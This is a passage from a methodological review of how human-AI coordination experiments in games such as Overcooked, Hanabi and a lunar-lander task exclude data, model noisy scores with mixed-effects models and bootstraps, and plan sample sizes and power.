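The argument for removing such games is that if a person spends a minute blocking the agent to see what happens, the score is a poor measure of how well the agent cooperates with someone trying to make soup. The counts of removed games give this view some support. If self-play agents had provoked the bad behaviour, they should have had more games removed than the agent trained with a human model, but they had fewer. This is weak evidence, because the counts include broken games and one person could account for up to five of the 41.

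The case against removing games in which people seem uncooperative is that the agent may have caused them to stop cooperating. Hu and colleagues (2022) warn that an agent with strange strategies can confuse people until they abandon their usual play or even quit. *Human–AI collaboration* compared several agents in a game with moving targets and found that people performed worst with the one that ignored their intentions, although that agent had the best individual score. Play that looks uncooperative may also have a purpose. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wants to make tomato soup and an agent trained with fictitious co-play that spoils the plan. A reviewer who expects the player to make onion soup might wrongly blame the player for the failure.

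Suppose agent A never gives way. In 80 of 100 games, people work around it and the team delivers 5 soups per game. In the other 20, they give up and deliver none. Agent B's teams deliver 4.5 soups in every game. A's average over all 100 games is 4, so B is the better partner. If researchers remove the 20 games as uncooperative, they lose the best evidence of A's flaw, and its average rises to 5, which makes it appear better than B.

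A within-participant design can help tell the two explanations apart. Someone who blocks every partner is probably playing around, while someone who cooperates with three agents and gives up on the fourth is probably reacting to that agent. Carroll and colleagues could not make this comparison because each participant played with agents from only one method. Their exclusions look reasonable given what they saw, but for the comparison with self-play, it is safer to quote the result with all games kept (p = .06).

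### Rules fixed in advance

Exclusion rules are safest when they rely on information from before the game or from outside it. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a preregistered study with human players only, discarded a game if more than 18% of the intended group dropped out of the waiting room. Nobody had played yet, so the rule could not depend on how the game went. *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (2025) set its criteria before the analysis and reported how many people failed each one. Four of the seven people it excluded had made too many poor choices in a control condition, which is a better test of effort than the games under comparison.

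A score cut-off is easy to fix in advance, but it can remove games that should be kept. Carroll and colleagues set minimum scores for their human pairs, such as 220 points on Cramped Room. If researchers applied these minimums to games with agents, they would remove the games that a bad agent had ruined.

Sometimes a person has to judge the recordings. For *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), two of the researchers reviewed playbacks from 71 participants and excluded those with missing data or passive play, leaving 68. Reviewers should not know which method they are watching. An agent's movements can reveal its method, so it helps to show reviewers only the human's actions. This prevents favouritism, but it doesn't solve the problem of agent A, whose partners really did give up.

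Researchers should therefore also publish the results with and without the exclusions, and the number removed at each step for each method. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* nearly does this. Of 310 people who began, 246 completed the game, 240 finished the whole experiment and 236 passed a final check. Another 44 doubted what they had been told about their group, and excluding them did not change the main findings. By contrast, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* reports 119 participants. It also reports that the researchers filtered out inactive people and wrong answers to trap questions, but its team-score statistics fit a standard analysis of only about 86 people.

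Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data, so that readers can check whether the rules changed afterwards. The road-choice experiment of September 2026 had a preregistered main test, and the analysis included all 240 participants, even the six who dropped out for good and others who sometimes ran out of time. The registry entry for *The Impact of AI on Team Cooperation*, another 2026 study, lists a planned sample of 400 people in six arms, with one test round before two formal rounds.

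*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes the plan closest to the studies discussed here. A person and an agent share the controls of a lunar lander. The researchers published their analysis plan before the study began. They will recruit 100 people through their university, regardless of gaming ability, and identify the four kinds of agent only by colour. They will count their hypothesis as supported only if their own agent beats all three others. The plan has no rule for removing people or games. In the pilot, participants tended to land either consistently or hardly ever, so keeping or removing the second group could greatly affect the results. It would be better to decide this before anyone plays.

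## Why scores with human partners are noisy and how to analyse them

Researchers compare scores to find out which method produced the better partners, but the method is only one of the things that affect each score. They have to estimate how much scores vary for other reasons, then judge whether the gap between two methods is larger than that variation would produce by chance.

### The parts of a score

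Take one game of Overcooked in which the team delivers 4 soups, in a study where the average is also 4. Quite large effects may have cancelled out:

4 soups = 4 (study average) + 0.5 (method) − 1 (layout) + 1.2 (person) − 0.2 (agent instance) + 0.3 (fit) − 0.8 (leftover)

In this example, the method is half a soup better than average, the layout is hard, and the person plays well with any partner. The agent instance is slightly worse than the method's other instances. The fit is positive, meaning this person and this agent do better together than their separate records suggest, perhaps because both tend to go clockwise. The leftover part is luck, such as pressing the wrong key at a bad moment.

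Separating the person's contribution to a score from the agent's takes many games, with each person playing with several agents and each agent with several people. Someone who scores well with every partner is probably skilled, and an agent that scores well with every person probably comes from a good training run.

Simmons, De Ath and Everson, in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, wrote out such an analysis in advance for their lunar-lander study. Each of 100 people will play 20 games alone, 20 with each of four kinds of agent, and 20 more alone. The researchers will average each block of 20 team games, which leaves four scores per person, and fit this model:

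yᵢⱼ = β₀ + βⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼₖ + εᵢⱼ

- yᵢⱼ is person *i*'s average score with method *j*.
- β₀ is the expected score of a typical person with a typical instance of the reference method, which is the researchers' own.
- βⱼ is how much higher or lower the expected score is with method *j*. The study exists to estimate the three values of βⱼ, one for each rival method.
- uᵢ is person *i*'s general skill, which raises or lowers all four of their scores equally.
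- vⱼₖ is how far instance *k* of method *j* departs from that method's average.
- εᵢⱼ is everything else: the fit between person and agent, and whatever luck remains after averaging 20 games.

The model needs no layout term because there is only one landing task. It includes a term for each block's position in the session, because randomising the order of the agents may not balance practice exactly.

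Statisticians call the βs fixed effects, because the question is only about these four methods. The us and vs are random effects, because the researchers aren't interested in person 17 or training run 6 specifically. They treat the people and the training runs as samples from larger populations and estimate how much the members of each population vary. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, likewise argues for treating test questions as a sample, alongside the people who answer them. A model with both fixed and random effects is called a mixed-effects model.

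To estimate v, Simmons and colleagues will train ten instances of each method and number them 1 to 10 at random. Each participant gets one number and plays with the instance of each method that has that number, and each instance plays with ten people. If a study has only one instance per method, as in Sarkar and colleagues' study, v and β always appear together, so no analysis can separate them.

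Ten instances are still few for estimating a variance. Simmons and colleagues accept this, but argue that the comparisons between methods will remain valid however imprecise the estimate is. That seems slightly too confident, because if the estimated variance between instances is zero, the model treats all ten as identical and its standard errors are too small.

Under their numbering, the ten people with the number 3 play with instance 3 of each method, and nobody else does. As a simple check, the researchers can therefore take the difference between two methods for each of these people, average the ten differences, and do the same for the other nine numbers. The ten resulting averages share no people or agents, so they are independent, and the researchers can run an ordinary t-test on them without estimating the variance between instances. This test is slightly less sensitive, because with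 ten values *t* has to exceed 2.26 instead of about 2.

### Why 500 games can be worth 192

Games played by the same person are not independent. Someone who is quick with the keys will tend to score above average in all five of their games, so their fifth game adds less information about the method than a new person's first game.

Let ρ be the correlation between two games by the same person, which is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people. If σ² is the variance of single scores, the average of one person's *m* games has variance

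ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent games would give σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which researchers in other fields use for grouped data. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, for example, applies it to students taught in the same seminar.

With 100 people, five games each and ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. The effective sample size is then 500 / 2.6, or about 192 independent games, and the true standard error is 1.6 times what a formula for 500 independent games would give. The effective sample size would be 500 at ρ = 0 and 100, one game per person, at ρ = 1. Adding more games per person helps less and less. At ρ = 0.4, twenty games each would raise the effective sample size only to 233, and it could not exceed 250 however many games these 100 people played.

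The value of 0.4 for ρ is an assumption. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between different people in the same group at 0 to 0.2, and two games by one person should usually be more alike. In the lunar-lander pilot, 20 people's average solo scores had a mean of 77 points and a standard deviation of 211, so skill matters a great deal in that game. When researchers publish the score for each game, others can estimate ρ instead of guessing it.

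Researchers can use clustered standard errors instead of fitting a full model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends them for tests of language models where several questions concern the same passage. The usual formula squares each score's distance from the average and adds up the squares. The clustered formula first adds up each person's distances, then squares each person's total and adds up those squares. If a person's five games are each 2 soups above average, they add 5 × 2² = 20 to the usual sum and (5 × 2)² = 100 to the clustered one. If some of the games are above average and others below, the distances largely cancel and the person adds little to the clustered sum.

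### What the published tests counted

The degrees of freedom, given in brackets after a test statistic, often show what the researchers counted as one observation. Carroll and colleagues report F(2, 224) = 6.49 for their comparison of three methods. If they had counted each of their 60 participants once, the second number would be at most 60 − 3 = 57. They must have counted games, at least 227 of them, or about four per person.

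The analysis also included the layout and the "player index", which is probably the participant's seat in the kitchen. The index can't have been a separate fixed effect for each participant, because each participant played with only one method, so the effects of the methods could not have been separated from differences between participants.

In a between-participant study, treating each game as an independent observation makes p-values too small. Dividing F by the design effect gives a rough correction. The reported test has p ≈ .002. With 57 degrees of freedom, four games per person and ρ = 0.2, F falls to about 4.1 and p rises to about .02. With ρ = 0.4, F is about 2.9 and p is about .06. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests using the largest group size as a cautious choice when groups are unequal. The largest group here is five games from one person, which gives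 p ≈ .09 at ρ = 0.4.

The evidence that the three methods differed with human partners is therefore weaker than it looks, even with the uncooperative games removed. A better test would subtract each layout's average from the scores, average the resulting scores for each person, and compare the methods using about 20 people for each. The error bars for single layouts don't have this problem, because Carroll and colleagues calculated them across participants.

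Strouse and colleagues included a random effect for each person. Their main comparisons have 1,707 degrees of freedom, which equals the 1,824 games with the four main methods minus 114 for the people and 3 for the differences between methods. This leaves no degrees of freedom for a layout term, and the description of the model mentions neither layout nor agent instance.

It also mentions no term for how well a particular person plays with a particular method. Each person played about four games with each method. If someone plays badly with self-play agents, all four scores suffer, but the model treats them as four independent pieces of evidence. In the worst case, the four games give only as much evidence as one, and the standard error should be twice as large. The difference between fictitious co-play and training with a behaviour-cloned model had t = 7.8. Doubling the standard error would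 reduce this to 3.9, which still gives p < .001, so the result doesn't depend on the missing term. It might depend on which instances of each method people played with, although the instances of fictitious co-play differed little in simulated tests.

A random slope is a model term that lets the difference between methods vary from person to person. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accented speech, describes two schools of thought on when to include one. Some researchers add as many random slopes as possible, and others add only those that significantly improve the model. Leaving them out tends to produce more false positives, while including them can hide real differences. Simmons and colleagues avoid the choice by first averaging each block, so each person contributes one number per method instead of 20.

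The 95% intervals in the graphs of Strouse and colleagues' paper treat every game as independent, unlike the paper's tests. With four games per person and ρ = 0.4, the error bars should be about 1.5 times as long to show how much a method's average would change with new participants. Even the corrected bars would be a poor guide to the difference between two methods, because the same people played with both.

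### Paired and unpaired tests

In a within-participant study, researchers can remove most of the effect of skill by subtracting each person's score with one method from their score with the other. The paired t-test uses the standard error of the average difference, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, where *n* is the number of people. With only two methods, a repeated-measures analysis of variance is the same test, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out, because its F is the square of the paired *t*.

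An unpaired test treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different people. If scores vary equally with both methods and each person plays one game with each, the paired standard error is √(1 − ρ) times the unpaired one, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. This correlation makes the paired comparison more precise, although it made games less informative in a between-participant study.

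Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play one game with each of six methods, so every comparison could have been paired. They used a paired test for the ratings, but for the scores they used Welch's t-test, an unpaired test that allows the two groups to have different variances. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between a person's scores with two methods (ρ) is 0.4, and one method leads another by 6 points. The standard error is then 3.3 points with the unpaired test (p ≈ .07) and 2.6 points with the paired test (p ≈ .02). At that correlation, the unpaired test with 73 people is only as precise as a paired test with 44.

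The actual loss may be larger because each participant played on only one of two layouts. The unpaired standard error is therefore also inflated by differences between the layouts, which pairing removes.

Where people are concerned, the mistake can hide a real difference but will rarely create a false one. Ignoring agent instances has the opposite effect and can make a difference look more certain than it is. Zhang and colleagues drew each agent at random from eight instances of its method, which is good design, so each instance met about nine people. But Welch's test treats those nine games as independent evidence about the method. If instances account for just 5% of the variation, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.4, and the p-values should be larger. The published averages aren't enough to tell which error is bigger. A mixed-effects model with terms for person, layout and instance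 would correct both.

### Resampling people and agents together

Researchers who don't want to rely on a statistical model's assumptions can use the bootstrap. They treat their data as a stand-in for the population, draw new data sets from it at random, and see how much the result changes. They should draw partners and training runs rather than single games, because a repeat of the study would have new partners and new training runs.

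Simmons and colleagues used a two-way cluster bootstrap for their simulated tests, in which ten instances of each method played with 15 partners from each pool, 40 games per pair. It works as follows:

1. Average the 40 games of each pair. This gives a table with ten rows, one per instance, and 15 columns, one per partner.
2. Draw ten rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some instances will appear more than once and others not at all.
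3. Draw 15 columns in the same way.
4. Build a new table from the drawn rows and columns. If one instance came up twice and one partner three times, their shared cell appears six times.
5. Record the average of the new table.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times (Simmons and colleagues did so 5,000 times). The range that holds the middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

To compare two methods that played with the same partners, researchers use the same random draw of partners (columns) for both. A difficult partner then lowers both averages, and its effect largely cancels in the difference between them. Researchers draw the training runs (rows) separately for each method, because run 4 of one method has no connection with run 4 of another.

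All instances in a table must also share one draw of columns. If each row had its own draw, lucky and unlucky sets of partners would tend to cancel out across instances. Simmons and colleagues warn that separate draws would understate the partners' contribution to the uncertainty by a factor of about √10, or roughly 3.

Resampling single games is a worse mistake. Let the standard deviation be 20 points between partners, 10 between instances, and 100 between games of the same pair. The table rests on 6,000 games, so luck in single games has almost averaged out. Differences between partners have averaged out over only 15 partners, and differences between instances over only ten. The correct standard error is

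√(20²/15 + 10²/10 + 100²/6000) ≈ 6.2 points

Resampling games divides everything by 6,000:

√((20² + 10² + 100²)/6000) ≈ 1.3 points

The resulting interval is almost five times too narrow. Ten times as many games would make the second figure much smaller but hardly change the first, so this interval becomes more misleading as the number of games grows.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out how accurate it is to resample rows and columns. Let N be the number of filled cells in the table. For a typical filled cell, let ν_A be the number of filled cells in its row and ν_B the number in its column, counting the cell itself both times. If the variances are σ_A² between rows, σ_B² between columns and σ_E² for what is left over, then the two formulas are:

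- True variance of the average: (ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_E²) / N
- Typical bootstrap estimate: ((ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_E²) / N

In the full table of ten instances and 15 partners, ν_A is 15 and ν_B is 10. The bootstrap uses 17 and 12 instead, so the interval is slightly too wide unless the leftover variance dominates. Some error is unavoidable, because McCullagh proved, in work Owen cites, that no bootstrap is exact for tables like this.

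Human studies often have much emptier tables. In Simmons and colleagues' plan, each person plays with only one of a method's ten instances, so only 100 of the 1,000 cells are filled and ν_B is 1. The bootstrap then counts the variance between people three times instead of once, so the interval for a method's average could be up to 1.7 times too wide. Resampling the ten numbers and keeping each number's people and agents together would be better. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters this way.

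The two-way version suits human studies in which each person plays with several instances of a method and each instance plays with many people. Researchers who also want to generalise to new layouts can resample the layouts too, since *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to three or more kinds of unit.

Resampling cannot make up for having very few units. If a method occasionally fails badly, ten training runs may not include such a failure, and the bootstrap can only reuse those ten runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that intervals based on the normal curve can be badly wrong for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For small clustered data sets, it favours a Bayesian model with a term for each cluster.

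### Crashes, zeros and uneven layouts

Many scores don't follow a bell curve. In the lunar lander, landing on target adds 100 points at the end of the game and crashing subtracts 100, so scores cluster around two values, and the average may be a score that hardly any game produces. Averaging 20 games per person reduces the effect of luck, but people still fall into two groups, those who usually land and those who rarely do.

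If the estimated person effects show these two groups, Simmons and colleagues will replace the single normal distribution for *u* with a mixture of two. The mixture describes the participants better but probably won't change the comparison between methods much, because every person plays with all four methods and *u* cancels. The more important issue is that an agent may help the two groups by different amounts. People who already land every time have little room to improve, so a method that helps beginners a lot could show only a modest average gain. A plot of each person's difference between two methods would show this.

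Simmons and colleagues also plan to analyse landings and crashes separately, to see whether an agent raises the scores of good games or limits the damage in bad ones, but this can mislead. Suppose people land 50 of 100 games with agent A and average 200 points in those landings. With agent B, they do just as well in the same 50 games and also land 20 that would have crashed with A, but these landings are untidy and score 100 points each. B's landings average 171 points, so A appears better at successful games although B is never worse. Comparing how often people land, and then the average score over all games, avoids this problem.

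Zeros are common in coordination games as well. Lost games of Hanabi score zero under the published rules, and so can short games of Overcooked in which the cooks keep colliding. A method with many zeros can have a very different spread of scores from one with few, but the simplest mixed-effects models assume that leftover variation is the same for all methods. Researchers can model the chance of a nonzero score separately from the size of the nonzero scores, with the same caution as for landings. They can also bootstrap over people and instances, which doesn't require scores to follow any particular distribution.

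Rank tests such as the Wilcoxon test, which Zhang and colleagues used for their ratings, don't assume a bell curve either, but they can measure something different from a test of averages. Suppose ten people play with both agents. With eight of them, agent A's team delivers one more soup than agent B's, and with the other two it delivers five fewer. B has the higher average, but the Wilcoxon test leans towards A because it uses the order of the differences and not their size. Someone choosing an agent for regular use may care more about the two large shortfalls, so researchers should decide which comparison they want before they see the scores.

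Average scores can differ between equally good methods if the methods have different mixes of layouts. Suppose teams average 10 soups on an easy layout and 4 on a hard one, whichever method they use. A method with 50 games on each layout averages 7. If another method loses 20 of its 50 hard games to exclusions or dropouts, its average rises to 7.75. Including a term for layout in the statistical model removes this error.

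Adding only a layout term still assumes that the gap between two methods is the same on every layout, which it often isn't. Most Overcooked studies use the same few hand-picked layouts, not a random sample, so it makes sense to treat layouts as fixed effects, estimate the gap on each, and report those gaps along with their plain average. Otherwise, layouts where teams make a lot of soup can dominate the result because their scores vary over a wider range.

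### Several comparisons at once

Comparing four methods in pairs takes six tests. If the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 26%. The tests in a real study overlap, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 5%. Carroll et al. and Strouse et al. both used Tukey's method for their scores, which makes each comparison stricter so that the chance of any false positive among all the pairs is about 5%.

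Simmons and colleagues will make three comparisons without a correction, and they are right that they don't need one, because their method has to win all three. If it is actually no better than one of its rivals, that comparison has at most a 5% chance of coming out significant, so the chance of wrongly declaring overall success is also at most 5%. The drawback is that a good method can easily fail one of the three tests by bad luck.

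The same reasoning covers Zhang and colleagues' claim that their method scored higher with people than all five others, but not the participants' ratings. Participants rated each agent on seven statements, and comparing one method with five others on every statement takes 35 tests. Even if no agent were better than another, we would expect one or two of those tests to give a p-value below .05. An isolated result just under that threshold therefore means little, although a consistent lead across related statements is harder to dismiss. Researchers who want to highlight single ratings can use Holm's method, which compares the smallest of the 35 p-values with .05/35, the next smallest with .05/34, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

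## How many people, games and trained agents a study needs

Studies have used very different numbers of people, games and training runs. One of the smaller studies was a contest for Hanabi agents at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which trained with a model of Kantack's own play. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained an Overcooked agent while a second program searched for simulated partners that the agent played badly with.

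| Study | People | Team games per person | Methods | Instances per method | Layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 5, all with one method | 3 | – | 5 |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 20 | 5 | – | 5 |
| Kantack (Hanabi) | 21 | 14 | 7 | 1 | – |
| Li and colleagues | 130 | – | 2 per person | – | – |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Siu and colleagues (Hanabi) | 241 | 8, of which 6 count | 8, but 2 per person | 1 | – |
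| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 2, but 1 per person |
| Simmons and colleagues (planned) | 100 | 80 | 4 | 10 | 1 landing task |

The number of people in a study can be a misleading measure of the evidence for each comparison. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, 114 people each played four games on each layout. Those 456 games per layout were divided among five kinds of agent, so each kind played about 91. Zhang and colleagues had about 36 games per kind of agent on each layout, because they split 73 people between two layouts. Each of their agent instances therefore played only four or five games on a layout.

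Siu and colleagues had the most people, but each person played with only two of the eight agents. About 60 people played with each agent, but on average only about nine played with both agents in any given pair, so most comparisons between two agents rely largely on different people.

A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Siu and colleagues write that they tested fewer agents with people because of the number of games needed for statistical power, but they give no power calculation. Kantack, Chaudhary and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Simmons and colleagues don't give one for their human studies either.

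### The variance of a difference between methods

A power calculation starts from the sources of variation in the mixed-effects model. The standard deviations are σᵤ for skill between people, σᵥ for differences between instances of a method, σₚₐ for the fit between a person and a method's agent, and σ for luck from one game to the next.

Suppose N people each play *m* games with every method, and the researchers spread them evenly over K instances of each. Luck averages out over all Nm games with a method, so it adds σ²/(Nm) to the variance of that method's average. A person's fit with an agent is the same in all *m* games, so it averages out only over people and adds σₚₐ²/N. Differences between training runs average out only over the K instances and add σᵥ²/K. The other method's average has the same three sources of error, and the variances add when researchers subtract one average from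 the other:

Within participants: variance of the difference = 2σᵥ²/K + 2σₚₐ²/N + 2σ²/(Nm)

Skill is missing because the same people play with both methods. In a between-participant study with N people per method, it no longer cancels:

Between participants: variance of the difference = 2σᵥ²/K + 2(σᵤ² + σₚₐ²)/N + 2σ²/(Nm)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in points, where a soup is worth 20. Let σᵤ = 30, σₚₐ = 15, σ = 40, σᵥ = 10 and K = 5. If 60 people play one game with each method, the variance is

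2 × 100/5 + 2 × 225/60 + 2 × 1600/60 = 40 + 7.5 + 53.3 = 100.8

The standard error is the square root of this, about 10 points. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to pass that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. The smallest difference this study can detect with 80% power is therefore about 28 points, or 1.4 soups per game.

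A between-participant study avoids carry-over between methods but needs more people. With 20 people per method, the variance is 40 + 112.5 + 160 = 312.5, so the standard error is 17.7 points and the smallest detectable difference is about 50. Matching the within-participant study would take about 90 people per method, or 270 for three methods. If each person played three games with their assigned method, about 55 people per method would be enough.

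With unlimited people, only the first term remains. The variance is then 40, the standard error is 6.3, and the smallest detectable difference is about 18 points, because the researchers trained only five instances of each method. This limit is based on the normal curve and is slightly too low. Using a *t*-test with five instances per method raises it to about 20 points. With one instance per method, the formula gives a limit of 40 points, or two soups.

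The first term matters only for conclusions about methods. The organisers of a contest like the one at Johns Hopkins want to know which of seven particular agents plays best with people, so it doesn't matter how another training run of the same method would play. Without that term, the 60-person study could detect a difference of about 22 points between two particular agents.

The formula also shows why results for single layouts are so uncertain. If the 60 people were divided among five layouts, only 12 would play on each. The smallest detectable difference on one layout would be about 52 points, compared with 28 for the study as a whole.

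### Spending a budget on people, games or training runs

The table shows how changes to the 60-person study affect its precision.

| Study | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people, 1 game per method, 5 instances | 10.0 | 28 |
| 10 instances instead of 5 | 9.0 | 25 |
| 2 games per method instead of 1 | 8.6 | 24 |
| 120 people instead of 60 | 8.4 | 24 |
| 2 games and 10 instances | 7.4 | 21 |
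| 240 people | 7.4 | 21 |

Doubling both the games and the training runs helps as much as recruiting four times as many people. Which is cheaper depends on the game and the method. At the $11 per participant that Zhang and colleagues paid, 180 more people would cost nearly $2,000. The alternative, in a study of four methods, is 20 more training runs and four more games per person. One run took Chaudhary and colleagues about a day. It took Simmons and colleagues 8 to 12 hours on a single processor thread, without a graphics card.

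Extra games add little time to a session because much of it is spent on other things. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues took a median of 34 minutes to complete a session of six games, each 200 timesteps long. At five timesteps a second, the speed used in Strouse and colleagues' study, those games would take four minutes in total. The rest of the session would have gone on instructions, a practice round and questionnaires.

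Researchers can work out the best number of games from these times. Let F be the fixed minutes per person, J the number of methods and *g* the minutes per game. For a given total of participants' time, the variance is lowest when

m = (σ/σₚₐ) × √(F/(Jg))

With the invented standard deviations, 15 fixed minutes per person, four methods and 1.5 minutes per game, this gives *m* ≈ 4. Having 32 people play four games with each method would take about the same total time as having 60 people play one, and would lower the standard error from 10 points to 8.9. Extra games don't help a study of first contact.

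Researchers can roughly estimate how many training runs a study needs by pairing several instances of each method with a human proxy in simulated games and measuring how much their average scores vary. Strouse and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.5 deliveries for fictitious co-play, or 10 points at 20 points per soup, though the simulated games were nearly twice as long as those with people. Such figures are only a guide to how much the instances will differ when paired with people.

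The instances also have to come from separate runs of the whole method, including the pool of training partners if the method uses one. If all ten instances learn from the same pool, they may be more alike than instances from ten separate pools, which would make σᵥ too small. Simmons and colleagues describe a single pool of 45 training partners for their own method, so their ten instances may provide little evidence of how another pool would turn out. Training a new pool for every instance would take far more computation.

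### What a null result means

If the difference between two methods is not significant, the methods may be equally good or the study may be too small to tell them apart. The confidence interval helps show which explanation is more likely. Suppose the 60-person study finds that method A leads B by 5 points, with a standard error of 10. The 95% interval then runs from about −15 to 25 points. A could be three-quarters of a soup worse than B or more than a soup better, so the study is too small to show whether the methods are about equally good.

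Chaudhary and colleagues found no significant difference on Counter Circuit between their method and two rivals (p = 0.349 and 1.0) and called the methods "statistically equivalent". They suggest that all three were close to the best possible score on that layout, which may be right, but the p-values are not evidence for it. A value of exactly 1.0 suggests that the p-values already include the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each one by the number of tests and caps the result at 1. With ten tests, the 0.349 would have been about 0.035 before the correction, which does not suggest equivalence.

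One p-value in the same set of tests is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Each of the 40 people played one game with each method, so a *t*-test that counted games could produce a p-value that small only if the two averages were hundreds of standard deviations apart. The researchers probably counted something much more numerous than games, perhaps timesteps. Their significant results are therefore less certain than the p-values suggest, although the largest differences may well be real.

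To show that two methods are practically equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference would not matter, then show that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. Suppose the margin is half a soup, or 10 points. The 60-person study can't show equivalence even if it finds no difference, because its interval extends more than 16 points either way. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the methods are equal, a study needs a standard error of about 3.4 points. With the same invented numbers, that requires about 210 people playing four games with each method, and 35 instances of each method. Demonstrating equivalence is much harder than finding a large difference, and few researchers would have the resources to do it for a whole method.

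### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A small study can find a significant difference only if its estimate is large. If the true difference is small, the estimate reaches significance only when luck adds to it, so the significant estimates are too high on average. Suppose method A is really 10 points better than B:

| | 60 people, within participants | 20 people per method, between participants |
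|---|---|---|
| Power | 17% | 9% |
| Smallest significant estimate | 20 points | 35 points |
| Average size of a significant estimate | 25 points | 43 points |
| Significant results that favour the worse method | 1% | 7% |

The true difference is 10 points, but an estimate that small would not be significant in either study. Taken together, the estimates are unbiased, but journals and abstracts favour the significant ones, which tend to be too large. This exaggeration is much smaller when power is high. If the true difference were 28 points, the 60-person study would detect it 80% of the time, and its significant estimates would be only about 12% too high on average.

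Exaggerated results also lead researchers to make later studies too small. If researchers read that A leads by 25 points and design a new study with 80% power to detect that lead, the study has only about a 20% chance of detecting the true lead of 10 points. If it finds no significant difference, people may conclude that A has no advantage. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

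Cyclone's average score with human partners fell from above 20 during development, when two people tried it, to 16.5 in the contest, with 21 people who were new to it. The drop may be due to chance, or the two early players may have been more skilled or more used to the agent's style. Kantack also uses the early scores to suggest that Cyclone may be a better partner than a human, because the pair of humans averaged only 17. Two people are far too few to support that, and Cyclone's contest average was slightly lower than 17.

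Cyclone's lead of about 4 points over an off-belief learning agent in the contest is better evidence. Each agent played two games with each of 21 people, or 42 games in total, although the caption to the published results gives at least 49. In Siu and colleagues' simulated tests, most agents' scores with unfamiliar programs had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. If scores with people have a standard deviation of 7 points and all 42 games are independent, the smallest detectable difference is about 4.3 points. Cyclone's lead is close to that limit, and the true lead may well be smaller.

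### Estimating power from pilot data

The formula works well when scores are roughly normal, or when each person's average covers many games and there are plenty of people. It is less reliable when many games score zero, or when people fall into distinct groups. Simulation can then estimate power from pilot data. For a study like the lunar-lander experiment, where each game ends in a landing or a crash, it could work as follows:

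1. Draw 100 people at random from the pilot players, putting each one back after the draw. This keeps the mixture of people who usually land and people who rarely do.
2. Give each person a chance of landing with each method. Start from their record in the pilot and add an assumed benefit for the method, plus random amounts for the agent instance and for the fit between person and agent.
3. Draw 20 landings or crashes for each person and method, and give each a score from the pilot's landings or crashes.
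4. Apply the planned exclusions and run the planned analysis on these invented data.
5. Repeat everything 1,000 times. The share of repetitions with a significant result is the estimated power, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points if the power is 80%.

Researchers should also run the simulation with no difference between the methods. If more than about 5% of those repetitions give a significant result, the planned analysis produces too many false positives. In the runs that include a difference, researchers can compare the average significant estimate with the true value to see how much a significant result is likely to overstate the difference.

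The mix of skilled and less skilled players can greatly change a study's power. Suppose a landing scores 300 points more than a crash, and skilled players land 95% of the time with either agent. Less skilled players land 20% of the time with agent A and 40% with agent B. If half the population is skilled, B's average lead is 30 points, and a study of 20 people playing 20 games with each agent has about 80% power. If 80% of the population is skilled, the lead falls to 12 points and the power to about 30%, although B helps less skilled players equally in both cases.

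Simmons and colleagues ran a pilot that could supply part of such a simulation. Twenty people from their department and its circle of colleagues each played ten games alone. These games show how skilled the players were and how much luck mattered, but skill mostly cancels in a within-participant study. Solo games give no information about σₚₐ or σᵥ, which are more important. A more useful pilot would have a few people play with several instances of two methods.

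A pilot of 20 people also gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even if scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be almost 1.5 times the pilot's. The required number of people grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the study might need twice as many as planned. Researchers can allow for this by running the simulation with several plausible standard deviations and choosing a sample large enough for the higher ones.

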